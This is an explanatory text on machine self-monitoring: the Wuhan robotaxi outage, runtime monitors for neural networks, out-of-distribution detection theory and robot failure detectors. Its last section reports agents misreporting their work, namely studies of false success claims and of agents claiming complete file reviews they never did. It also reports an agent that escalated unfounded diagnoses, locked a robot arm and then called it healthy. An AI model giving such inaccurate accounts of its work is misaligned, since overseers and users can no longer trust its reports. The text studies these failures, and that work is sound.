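Wuhan police began receiving reports of stopped robotaxis at about 9 p.m. on 31 March 2026. A traffic officer said at least 100 were affected, according to a Reuters article in The Standard. After initial inquiries, the police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries.

The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* describes a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed a message that the driving system had malfunctioned and staff would arrive in about five minutes. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a Chinese report on the service's return, quotes what seems to be the same passenger at greater length. The screen also displayed an instruction to stay in the car with the seat belt on. The passenger pressed the emergency button when nobody had come after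 ten minutes. An employee answered within seconds, blamed a network fault and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger left.

Other passengers had more trouble. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site ifeng, describes one whose emergency calls kept getting cut off and who called customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Local media reported that some people were trapped for nearly two hours. The doors could be opened, but some cars had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, and their passengers were afraid to get out with traffic passing on both sides.

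The five-minute promise may have been reasonable for a single breakdown. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 20 recovery crews and each needs 20 minutes to reach a car and deal with it. If one car stops, its passenger waits 20 minutes at most. If 100 stop, the crews need five rounds, and the last passengers wait about 100 minutes. Showing the same estimate in both cases misleads people about whether to wait or call the police. An honest message would have said that many cars had stopped and that nobody knew when help would come.

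Baidu hasn't publicly explained the outage. Its customer service confirmed the day after it that the company had suspended the service throughout Wuhan. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau said the authorities would publish their findings. But in late July The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither Baidu nor the government had disclosed details of the cause, and FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu still hadn't.

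The cause of the stoppage remains unconfirmed. The most specific explanation comes from a commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026). It claims, without giving a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. The employee's mention of a network fault fits this claim, but an employee answering emergency calls might not have known the cause. Someone in the industry suggested to another Chinese outlet that an unexpected event had triggered a safety self-check, which could have been a check of the connection or of something else. A faulty software update could also stop 100 cars at once.

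The authorities took the outage seriously but published little about it. The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports that China stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and told local governments to review the vehicles' safety. The review ended in late June and licensing resumed. By August, passengers could order Apollo Go cars in some outlying parts of Wuhan. Officials may have learned the cause in private, but passengers and other companies have no public report comparable to the one on Qantas Flight 72.

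### When stopping is not safe

A *minimal risk condition* is the stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle must reach to reduce the risk of a crash when it can't or shouldn't continue its trip. The term comes from SAE J3016, the industry standard that also defines the levels of driving automation. At level 3, the system may rely on a person to take over when it reaches its limits. At level 4, it must reach a minimal risk condition on its own.

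Stopping in the lane may only be a nuisance on a quiet side street, but on a ring road it can be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit. For example, a driver may be following a van at 72 kilometres per hour when the van swerves, revealing a stopped robotaxi 40 metres ahead. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car covers 30 metres before it begins to brake. Hard braking over the last 10 metres reduces its speed only to about 60 kilometres per hour, so the cars collide at that speed unless the driver can swerve too. The driver would have needed about 63 metres to stop in time.

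The Wuhan police reported no injuries, but according to the ifeng commentary, some drivers hit the stopped cars from behind. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), an article in a Korean technology newspaper, also reports rear-end collisions.

Smith has argued for several years that the standard should set a minimum level of safety for a minimal risk condition. If a car waiting for remote help pauses in a live lane in a way a human driver wouldn't, he thinks level 3 may be the more accurate classification. That classification would be awkward for a company that advertises a driverless service. His argument seems right for a car that can't leave the lane without remote help. It is less clear for a car that would soon have moved by itself, so data on how long each stop lasted would be useful.

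A car that loses its connection usually still has working cameras, brakes and steering, so it could leave the junction, pull onto a shoulder or continue slowly to an exit. After a serious sensor fault, stopping in the lane may be the best choice left. A rule that always stops the car treats these faults alike, much as Ariane 5's inertial units shut down after any exception. A better rule would depend on what the car can still do, which requires only the status report described at the start, not a diagnosis.

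Kim cites Chinese press analysis that a safe stop may be right for one car but create a new danger for the city's traffic when dozens stop together. The usual case for stopping assumes that other traffic can get round the car and that somebody can soon collect it, and both become less likely as more cars stop. The risk of 100 stopped cars is therefore more than 100 times the risk of one.

### What each person needed to know

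The same stopped car affected several groups of people, who needed different information:

| Receiver | What they needed to know | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Whether to stay or get out, how to open the door, and when help would really come | In Wuhan, an instruction to stay and a promise of help in five minutes |
| Remote staff | Which cars were blocking people, which to release first, and whether the requests had one cause | In San Francisco, a surge of separate requests |
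| Police, firefighters and dispatchers | Where the cars were, whether anyone was coming, and how to move them | In San Francisco, a hotline that often kept them on hold |
| Other drivers | That the car ahead had stopped and might not move | In San Francisco, hazard lights |

Passengers have the most difficult decision, because the safest choice depends on the traffic around them. If the car can't continue, Waymo tells riders to stay seated with their belts on, but says they may use their own judgment and leave. When the software detects an interrupted trip, support staff contact the rider. The Drive reports that one San Francisco rider, about a minute from his destination, waited several minutes, phoned customer support and then walked the rest of the way. Getting out was sensible in slow city traffic, but would have been dangerous on the Wuhan ring road. Even if the driving software can't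 continue, the car could use its sensors to show riders which door is safer and whether a vehicle is approaching.

Firefighters mainly need a way to move the stopped car. According to SFMTA, they first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from other work. The car would save them time if it showed immediately that nobody was going to move it remotely, and it wouldn't need to explain why it had stopped.

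Hazard lights are the least informative of these messages. They warn other drivers to be careful, but look the same whether the car will move in five seconds or has to wait for a recovery crew, so a driver behind it can't tell whether to wait or go round.

After the emergency, city officials also asked for the number, length and location of the stops so that they could plan for an earthquake or a larger fleet. Waymo released the total voluntarily but continued to claim confidentiality for its regular reports. A company may have good commercial reasons to keep some operating data private, but those reasons seem weak for data about a car stopped on a public road, where anyone nearby can see it.

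### What the rules require

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, contains detailed rules for warning a human driver. It covers cars that keep their lane automatically while a driver remains ready to take over. The system must keep checking itself for failures and confirming that it performs as it should. For instance, it can confirm that a sensor has detected an object at the manufacturer's full claimed range since the car started. This is better evidence that the sensor works than a lack of error messages, because a sensor covered in dirt may report no fault.

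When the system reaches its limits or detects a failure, it must prompt the driver to take over. The prompt must become more insistent within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded ten seconds after the prompt began, the car can begin a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once. These times allow for the slow responses measured in the takeover experiments, but they are no use to a robotaxi with nobody in the driving seat.

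A newer UN regulation on automated driving systems is meant to cover driverless vehicles as well. It would require manufacturers to present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe, and to report on the vehicle's performance in use. The UN's forum for vehicle rules aimed to adopt it in June 2026. Regulation 157 came into force about seven months after adoption, so the new one would probably take effect in early 2027.

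China's planned standard deals most directly with a lost connection. According to the ifeng commentary, officials completed the approval draft of a mandatory national standard on the safety of automated driving systems on 16 June 2026. Under the draft, if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must respond reasonably and can't leave the problem to remote staff. The draft won't be binding until it is approved and published, and in late July The Straits Times described China's rules for highly automated driving as still being drafted.

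This requirement would address the cause that the commentary suggests for Wuhan, but if stopping in the middle lane counts as a reasonable response, a car could comply and still leave its passengers stranded. Regulators could test the rule by cutting a car's connection at several points on a real route and recording where it stops.

California requires a communication link between a driverless car and its remote operators. The link must provide the car's location and status, and let passengers and staff talk to each other, but the requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer. The state's Public Utilities Commission has asked whether it should set a maximum response time for customer support. Waymo opposed a limit, arguing that suitable staffing levels will change as fleets grow and cars learn to handle more problems alone, and that it saw no sign customers had generally waited too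 long. But average waits on normal days don't show how long people wait in emergencies, when response time matters most, so a limit would need to cover emergencies as well.

The commission also requires companies to report every stop of at least two minutes in which a car can't proceed without help. The city doesn't automatically receive this information. A state law, AB 1777, should help more during an emergency. Starting in July 2026, companies must maintain a dedicated phone line for emergency officials, fit each driverless car with a device for two-way voice communication, and direct their cars away from an area within two minutes of an official request. On the night of the blackout, Waymo already had a hotline and the city was already sending messages asking cars to stay away, so the law's effect will depend on how strictly the state enforces it.

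California's Department of Motor Vehicles was drafting rules on remote drivers in December 2025, according to a Reuters analysis in Cyprus Mail. In the same article, Koopman and Cummings call for extra permit conditions once a fleet passes a certain size, which would require the company to show it can handle a large-scale failure. San Francisco wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets and to practise them with the city in discussions and on the road.

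Fleet-wide exercises are worthwhile because testing one car can't reveal a backlog. One Waymo car at a dark traffic signal would probably have received its confirmation within seconds. To find out what happens when hundreds of cars request confirmation at once, the company has to simulate that load with some staff unavailable, some connections down and a dispatcher trying to get through on the hotline.

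## Neural networks in control: detecting inputs they cannot handle

Waymo's cars could request help at dark traffic signals because their software had detected its own uncertainty. A neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules, can be badly wrong without any sign of uncertainty. There may also be no broken part for a self-test to find.

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a neural network that helps an unmanned aircraft taxi along a runway. The network has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters learned in training. It uses each colour image (360 by 200 pixels) from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading error and its *cross-track error*, the sideways distance from the centreline. A conventional controller turns these estimates into steering commands.

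Suppose engineers trained this network only on morning images. In the afternoon the shadows fall the other way, and the network treats a shadow's edge as the centreline. The camera, memory and processor are all working correctly, and a second computer running the same network would give the same wrong answer. The fault is in what the network learned, so even a self-test that covered every hardware fault would miss it.

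Such failures are fairly easy to find in a simulator. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched automatically for conditions that would make an experimental Boeing taxiing network fail. In some of them, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network using these results eliminated several of the failures. But such a search covers only the conditions someone chose to vary, so engineers also want a *runtime monitor*, a separate component that checks the network while it operates.

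### What a monitor can measure

The cheapest signal is the network's own confidence. A network that sorts images into classes gives each class a score, and the *softmax* formula converts the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

confidence in a class = exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) over all classes

If "runway" scores 4, "taxiway" 1 and "grass" 0, the confidence in "runway" is 54.6 ÷ 58.3, or 94%. The formula only compares the listed classes, so an image of a car park also gets confidences that add up to 100%, and one of them may well be 94%.

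A network's confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the network is right. Of 1,000 images classified with 90% confidence, the network should get about 900 right. Engineers can check this on labelled images and adjust the confidences to fit, but the adjustment holds only for similar images. For example, a network might report 90% confidence on 1,000 morning images and 1,000 afternoon images, but get about 900 of the morning images right and only 600 of the afternoon ones. Its confidence would then be misleading in the afternoon. In the review *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), company founder Barak Or writes that a high probability from the model is not a safety certificate.

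Another approach is to train several networks separately for the same job and measure how much they disagree. Such a group is called an *ensemble*. Five networks might estimate the cross-track error, in metres, like this:

| Image | Five estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Afternoon | −1.0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

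The average is the same in both rows, and only the spread shows that the afternoon estimate is unreliable. But if all five networks were trained on the same morning images, they may all misread a shadow in the same way and give similar wrong estimates. Ariane 5's two identical units had the same weakness. Ensembles also multiply the computation needed for training and running the network.

A monitor can also measure how far an input is from the training data. If the average brightness of the training images was 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 145 is 4.5 standard deviations away. In practice, monitors often compare the network's internal features, the numbers it calculates from an image on the way to its answer. If the designers have examples of failures too, they can use the difference between two distances:

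score = distance from the nearest successes − distance from the nearest failures

An input 5 units from the successes and 2 from the failures gets a score of 3, the difference between the two distances, which suggests the network may fail. Using only the distance from successes would cause many false alarms in a machine meant for new situations, because the network can often handle unfamiliar inputs.

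The last signal is consistency, either between sensors or over time. If the network's estimate is half a metre left of the centreline and the GPS position is 4 metres right of it, at least one is wrong. If the network's estimate jumps by 4 metres in a tenth of a second, at least one of its estimates is wrong, because an aircraft can't move sideways that fast. These checks don't require knowledge of the training data, but they miss errors that are steady and affect every source, as when a robot smoothly follows a bad plan.

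### Why no detector works for every input

An input unlike the training data is usually called *out-of-distribution*. A detector trained only on normal inputs has to draw a boundary around them without having seen anything outside it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no method can do this in general.

Detecting abnormal inputs is called *learnable* if a method's error rate approaches the best that any detector of the chosen type can achieve as the number of training examples grows. The method must do this for every combination of normal and abnormal inputs under consideration.

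A method that learns only from normal inputs can't always produce the most accurate detector if normal and abnormal inputs overlap. For example, a foggy image could be either kind. If abnormal inputs are rare, a detector makes the fewest mistakes by accepting the image, and if they are common, by rejecting it. The training examples are all normal, so they don't show how common abnormal inputs are. The method therefore produces the same detector in both cases, and in one of them that detector makes the wrong choice about the image.

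The problem can remain even without overlap. Normal examples leave gaps between them, and the examples don't show whether a gap contains uncollected normal inputs or abnormal ones. Fang and colleagues' proof for this case applies to detectors that draw boundaries of limited complexity, can reject any given input, and have no upper limit on how many inputs they accept.

They also found conditions under which detection is learnable:

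- For ordinary fully connected networks, with no overlap, it is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite.
- If there are only finitely many possible distributions of normal inputs, it is learnable if and only if a compatibility condition holds. Roughly, one detector must be close to the best for every kind of abnormal input that could accompany the same normal ones.
- It is learnable for images when the abnormal ones clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style.

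The finite case is less helpful than it seems. The number of possible digital images is finite, but if each colour value takes 8 bits, the taxiing camera can produce 2 to the power of 1,728,000 of them. A guarantee that holds as examples accumulate therefore gives little indication of the results from a few thousand examples.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, removed the limit on the detector's complexity and allowed the number of examples needed to vary from case to case. Lack of overlap was still not enough, but several stronger assumptions were:

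| What the designer assumes, besides no overlap | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | No |
| Normal and abnormal inputs are more than a known distance apart | Yes |
| The density of either the normal or the abnormal inputs changes smoothly, within a known limit | Yes |
| The normal inputs fill a region with no holes or dents | Not if inputs have two or more dimensions |
| The same, and the normal inputs have a probability density | Yes, but no fixed number of examples is always enough |

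A detector can succeed when the minimum distance between normal and abnormal inputs is known. If every abnormal input is more than 10 units from every normal one, the detector can accept anything within 10 units of a training example without ever accepting an abnormal input. Its false alarms become rarer as new examples fill the gaps. If the normal inputs also lie within a region of known maximum size, a fixed number of examples is enough.

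Afternoon light doesn't satisfy this assumption, because it develops gradually out of morning light with no gap between them, and fog thickens gradually too. The theory therefore offers the least assurance about ordinary changes in weather and lighting, which are among the most likely causes of trouble on a runway. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier results to detectors that only rank inputs by how unusual they are, and again concluded that different situations need different methods. A claim that a monitor detects "unfamiliar inputs" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which ones.

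### A taxiing aircraft with independent monitors

A designer can avoid part of this problem by monitoring the aircraft's position as well as the network's input. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) described such a system for an aircraft that used a neural network to find the runway centreline. The system relied on the network for performance and on conventional software to keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the network did.

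| Monitor | How it works | When the system used it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the measured velocity to get the cross-track error | Whenever possible |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | When GPS was unavailable or less accurate, and to correct the GPS estimate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others was available |
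| Network confidence | Checks whether the image resembles the training data | To decide whether the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping |

The order of preference makes sense because errors accumulate when a monitor adds up measurements. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second puts the position estimate off by 3 metres after a minute. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts it off by 18 metres in the same time, so the inertial estimate is useful only briefly.

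A selector chose the position monitor with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then ordered normal speed, slow speed or a halt. The manager based this choice on where the aircraft was and where it would be if it braked. Slowing down shortened the stopping distance and gave the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoided some unnecessary stops on the runway. Engineers generated the selector and the manager from formal specifications, with proofs that the software met them.

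Many designs of this type, known as *Simplex* architectures, switch to a simpler controller that engineers can verify fully. A delivery robot, for instance, might switch from a neural network to a basic obstacle-avoidance program. Cofer's aircraft slowed or stopped instead of switching to a backup steering controller. This fail-safe design depends on the runway being a safe place to stop, which it isn't if another aircraft is about to land.

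To test the monitors, the team deliberately trained networks on images from only part of the day. One learned from morning images and operated at 4 p.m., and another learned from afternoon images and operated at noon. In both demonstrations the monitors intervened in time to keep the aircraft safe. The team gave no rates of missed failures or false alarms, so the results show that the design can work but not how reliably.

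The main advantage of the position monitors is that they can detect an error by the network whatever its cause. A shadow, a dirty lens and a programming error all move the aircraft away from the centreline, and GPS can detect each deviation. A dirty lens would also disable the computer vision monitor, which is a good reason not to depend on that monitor alone.

Cofer also questioned whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are simpler to verify than the network, which is the main doubt about the approach. They can for an aircraft following a painted line. He and Schumann have continued this work at NASA in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, aiming to support the objectives that Europe's aviation regulator sets for systems that learn.

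### Failure detectors for robots

A GPS receiver cannot measure whether a robot has folded a towel properly, so for household and factory robots, researchers have built monitors that learn to recognize success.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) present FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs because, they argue, failures are too varied to collect. In one simple task, putting a square on a peg, the same robot dropped the square early, dropped it late, failed to pick it up, or left it tilted in several ways.

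Their most successful score comes from a network that learns to convert observations from successful runs into random noise of a standard size. The score is the sum of the squared components of the network's output, which tends to be larger for unfamiliar observations. In two dimensions, an ordinary observation might become (0.5, −1), which scores 1.25, and an unfamiliar one might become (3, −4), which scores 25.

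Xu and colleagues tested several such scores on four simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot that folded a towel or cleaned up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for example by raising the camera 10 centimetres during a run or by giving the robot a green towel when it had learned with white and grey ones. They used 2,000 test runs in simulation but only 50 with the real robot.

They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of two percentages: the share of failures that raise an alarm and the share of successes that don't. It averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot, where guessing would give 50%. These averages use whichever score did best in each test, so a designer who has to choose one score in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

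A detector with an accuracy of about 75% would give an operator many false alarms. Suppose it catches 75% of failures, raises an alarm in 25% of successful runs, and one run in ten fails. In 1,000 runs, it would raise 75 real alarms and 225 false ones. Silence would be more informative, because only 25 of the 700 runs without an alarm would be failures, or about 3.6%, compared with 10% of all runs.

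*SAFE* (2025) covers robots meant to do many different tasks. Their *vision-language-action models* turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% at new ones. The failure detector therefore also has to work on tasks it wasn't trained on, without treating every unfamiliar task as a failure.

SAFE reads the features in the model's last layer and passes them to a small network of one or two layers. This network learns from successful and failed runs, with one label for each whole run, so nobody has to mark the moment things went wrong. One version gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, while another uses a network with a memory of earlier steps.

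The simulated tests covered three models and several robots. There was also a real robot arm with 13 tasks, each of which it had completed 30 times and failed 30 times. In each test, the researchers kept some tasks out of the detector's training. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen failed run would get a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 50% is again no better than guessing. The simulated results allow a comparison of the signals described earlier:

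| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence: the least likely part of each movement | 56% | 62% |
| Disagreement: the spread of 10 proposed movements | 71% | 71% |
| Distance from past successes and failures | 81% | 74% |
| Consistency between successive plans | 74% | 74% |
| SAFE, adding up scores | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, with a memory | 82% | 77% |

The two rows for the confidence and consistency methods slightly overstate their performance, because these methods applied to only some of the models. Even so, confidence did badly. When a robot has several equally good ways to pick up a cup, each gets a low probability. Distance worked almost as well as SAFE on familiar tasks but lost more accuracy on new ones. The noise-based score from FAIL-Detect, which the researchers adapted to use failures as well, fell from 80% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones.

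SAFE's advantage is modest, and it wasn't the best method in every test. But it adds less than a millisecond per step, much less than some of its rivals. Generating 10 movements instead of one made the robot models 1.5 to 2.2 times slower. In Xu and colleagues' tests, a consistency method that generates 256 movements took 1.45 seconds per step, compared with about 0.04 seconds for their noise-based score.

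It is harder to judge how much warning the detectors give. FAIL-Detect usually raised its alarm before an average successful run would have ended, while the slow consistency method usually raised it afterwards. *SAFE* compares its alarms with the moments when human observers thought a run had gone wrong, and some of the alarms may have come earlier. But in many examples from both studies, the alarm came as the object slipped from the gripper or after the robot had frozen. An alarm as the object slips is early enough to stop the robot from continuing with an empty gripper, but too late to keep a fragile object from breaking.

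### Choosing the alarm threshold

A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. Both robot studies use *conformal prediction*, which sets the threshold from past runs and limits the rate of false alarms. The simplest version takes four steps:

1. Collect 99 successful runs that the detector didn't use in training.
2. Record the highest score in each run, since one high score is enough to raise the alarm.
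3. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
4. For a false-alarm target of 5%, use the 95th smallest as the threshold.

The general rule is to add one to the number of runs, multiply by the share of successful runs that should raise no alarm, and round up. With 99 runs, this gives 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the 95th smallest score is the threshold. If that score is 3.2, the monitor raises an alarm whenever a new run's score exceeds 3.2.

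This works because a new successful run, if it arose in the same way as the other 99, is equally likely to have a score of any rank from 1 to 100. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it is among the top five, which has a probability of 5%, or slightly less if some scores are tied. The argument doesn't depend on how the score works or on the shape of its distribution. A 5% target requires at least 19 runs, because with fewer the threshold would have to be higher than every score in the list.

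The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected, so the threshold from one particular set can have a true rate of 3% or 8%. The 5% target also applies to each run, so a robot that completes 200 runs a day would raise about 10 false alarms a day.

The essential assumption is *exchangeability*, which means that the new run could just as well have been one of the 99. New lighting, a worn gripper or an updated network can all violate it. When Xu and colleagues set the threshold under normal conditions on the real robot and then changed the starting conditions, most methods performed worse, and at times the monitor flagged nearly every run, including successful ones. This may be partly because the successful runs had become slow and jerky. Setting a new threshold for the changed conditions helped, but this requires successful runs under those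 conditions, which nobody has when the change is unexpected.

*SAFE* has a similar gap, because its thresholds come from familiar tasks but are tested on new ones. The scores may transfer well, but the mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly cover the new tasks.

The guarantee also places no limit on missed failures, because all 99 runs were successes. A monitor that raised an alarm at random in 5% of runs would meet the same target but miss 95% of failures.

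To limit missed failures, engineers need data from failed runs. With 99 such runs, they could set the threshold at the 5th smallest score and raise an alarm at or above it. The probability of missing a new failure of the same kind would then be at most 5%. If this threshold were 2.1 and the threshold from the successful runs were 3.2, no single threshold could meet both targets. The engineers would have to accept more false alarms or more missed failures, or find a better score.

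In both studies the threshold also varies during the run. A score may normally rise while the robot is grasping an object and fall afterwards. A fixed threshold would have to be high enough for the grasp, which would make the detector insensitive the rest of the time.

### What to do and report after an alarm

An alarm from one of these scores rarely identifies the cause. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grip may have been unsuitable, or the arm may have moved too late. All three have the same outcome, so engineers need evidence from the separate components, such as the time of the last position measurement, to tell them apart.

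The machine can often choose a safe response without this diagnosis. Or lists five possible decisions about a proposed movement: authorize it, modify it, block it, use a fallback or refer it to a person. In his example, a warehouse robot wants to travel at 1.2 metres per second. It needs 0.25 seconds to react, can brake at 1.6 metres per second squared, and must keep a margin of 0.2 metres:

stopping distance = 1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2² ÷ (2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 metres

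If something blocks the robot's view and it can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the movement isn't safe, however high the network's confidence. Slowing to 1 metre per second would reduce the stopping distance to 0.76 metres, so the robot could continue at that speed without identifying what was blocking its view. If it can't confirm any clear floor, it has to stop.

Stopping a robot arm is usually safe if its hand is empty, but less so if it is holding a pan of hot oil over a stove, so the response must depend on the task as well as the detector's score. The fallback should also avoid relying on the input that caused the alarm, because a simpler controller that uses the same blinded camera will lack the same information.

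Robots that ask people for help have the same problem of scale that Waymo had. If 1,000 robots each complete 20 runs an hour, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 1,000 unnecessary requests an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, that is full-time work for more than eight people. Robots that can safely pause and retry should probably do so before asking for help.

The report to a person should describe what is known. For the taxiing aircraft it might be "camera position unreliable, GPS position available, slowing down". This is a status report, and it is more useful than a bare score of 3.7 or a guess about shadows. (Some models could also produce an explanation in words, but whether such explanations are accurate is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

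*Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a vocabulary for such reports that Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2024) designed and used on driverless shuttle buses. Each check returns OK, WARNING, ERROR, IGNORE or UNKNOWN. IGNORE is for parts that don't currently matter. UNKNOWN distinguishes "unable to tell" from "no problem", which Flight 447's stall warning could not do. A monitor for a neural network should return UNKNOWN when the monitor's own input is missing, instead of leaving the last score in place.

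A component's fault may also affect its report on itself, so Orf and colleagues combine self-reports with outside checks, such as comparing the objects found by two separate detection methods. They also account for which components depend on which others. A system like this could have spared the Qantas pilots some of their 22 messages by showing that most of the problems came from one data unit.

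The machine should save the images, sensor readings and proposed movements from before and after each alarm, so that maintainers have evidence the score doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues suggest examining these periods to identify types of failure that nobody had listed in advance. If engineers use the saved runs to retrain the network, they also have to collect new successful runs and reset the threshold, because the old scores came from a different network.

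## Language-model agents that report on themselves

The taxiing monitor in the last section could send a status report, but only in phrases that engineers had written beforehand. A *language model*, a neural network trained on text, can write its own report. An *agent* is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read files and operate equipment. It can describe in ordinary sentences what it has done, what has gone wrong and why.

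A language-model agent can report faults that nobody listed in advance. But the process that writes the report may be faulty too, which is a weakness of any self-test. A mistaken report is also hard to recognise, because a language model that is wrong usually still produces a sensible sentence, whereas a broken sensor sometimes gives an impossible reading.

### An agent that repaired hardware

Octopus, which its developers tested in 2026, uses an agent to connect a computer to its hardware. The agent lists the attached devices, works out what each can do, then writes and starts the software that operates them. It then regularly checks the logs and readings and repairs whatever seems broken.

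In one test, the agent installed a software library for a camera. The installation succeeded and the automatic checks passed, but the camera tools failed when they ran. The agent read the error message in the log, named the three affected tools and concluded that two versions of the library were in conflict. It reinstalled one version and restarted the software. The next attempt to take a picture worked, 58 seconds after the agent detected the fault. Both the specific error message and the successful repair supported the agent's diagnosis.

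A harder case arose while Octopus ran a robot arm unattended for more than 11 hours. The arm's control software wrote its log to a file that the agent had no instructions to read, so the agent found missing entries instead of an error message. It correctly inferred that the software was repeatedly crashing without reporting it. But a healthy program that logged to the wrong file would have left the same gap. After five rounds of repair by the agent, the software ran for 2 hours and 17 minutes without trouble, which is better evidence for the diagnosis than the missing entries were.

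Then the elbow joint began to overheat. The agent's first response was correct, but over the next 2 hours and 36 minutes it made 19 interventions, and its diagnosis kept getting worse. The arm's motors report only position, load, voltage and temperature. A camera also monitored the arm throughout.

| What the agent concluded or did | Evidence available |
|---|---|
| The elbow was hot, so it limited the motor's force and running time | A genuine temperature signal |
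| The gears had sheared | No sensor for gear damage, and no support from the camera |
| The structure had tiny fractures | No sensor for fractures, and no support from the camera |
| There was a fire risk, so it disabled three joints and locked the arm | The temperature signal, but no support from the camera |
| The arm was healthy | No fault reports, because it had disabled every joint that could send one |

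The last report continued for 1 hour and 27 minutes. It gave the same output for "no fault" and "unable to tell", as the stall warning on Flight 447 did.

The agent's memory explains much of the escalation. The agent kept a running prose summary that it wrote in one episode and read in the next, and nothing ever removed a conclusion from it. A guess about damage could therefore reappear as an established fact, alongside a temperature reading the agent had already taken into account.

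As an invented example, suppose the odds of gear damage are 1 to 100 before the joint gets hot, and the heat doubles them to 2 to 100. Counting the same evidence again in each of 19 episodes would raise the odds to more than 5,000 to 1 in favour of damage. The agent didn't calculate odds, but rereading its own conclusions could have had a similar effect.

Locking the arm did little harm, because a test rig can safely stay still. If the errors had accumulated in the other direction, the same kind of memory could have led the agent to dismiss a real fault. The deployments don't show how common either error is, because the developers recorded 33 repair episodes as they occurred and didn't plant faults to measure how many diagnoses were right.

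### Reports of success after failure

Several studies have measured a simpler kind of false report, in which an agent fails at a task but reports that it succeeded. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success* and identifies it by comparing the agent's claim with the state of the system it was supposed to change. For example, an airline's agent might tell a customer that a $686 refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

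Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations involving eight families of models. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those (36%) the closing message described the task as done. Advani's program classified the messages by their wording, and people who checked 200 of them agreed with it on 91.5%.

In about 6% of all conversations, the agent claimed success but had failed. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. A customer would be right to believe the agent most of the time, which makes the exceptions easy to overlook.

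False successes made up between 13% and 79% of failures, depending on the model. They made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This fits the idea that an outside check discourages false reports, but Advani tested only one setting with such a check, which had 15 false successes, and other differences between the tasks could explain the result.

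In a second set of tasks, agents wrote programs to operate personal apps such as calendars and shopping accounts, then recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. Agents recorded "success" for 76% of the 1,879 failed runs with a recorded result. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. The models were old, including GPT-4o, so the figure is a poor guide to current ones.

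Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, used much newer models and tested instead whether agents had done the work they reported, regardless of whether the result was correct. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service, and to report how thoroughly they had done so. All the files would have fitted in the models' working memory. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found nowhere else in the collection. They also planted defects to see whether the agents would report them.

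| What happened | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 366 | 32% |
| It left files unopened and disclosed this | 152 | 77% |
| It left files unopened and didn't mention this | 213 | 42% |
| It left files unopened and reported a complete review | 409 | 58% |

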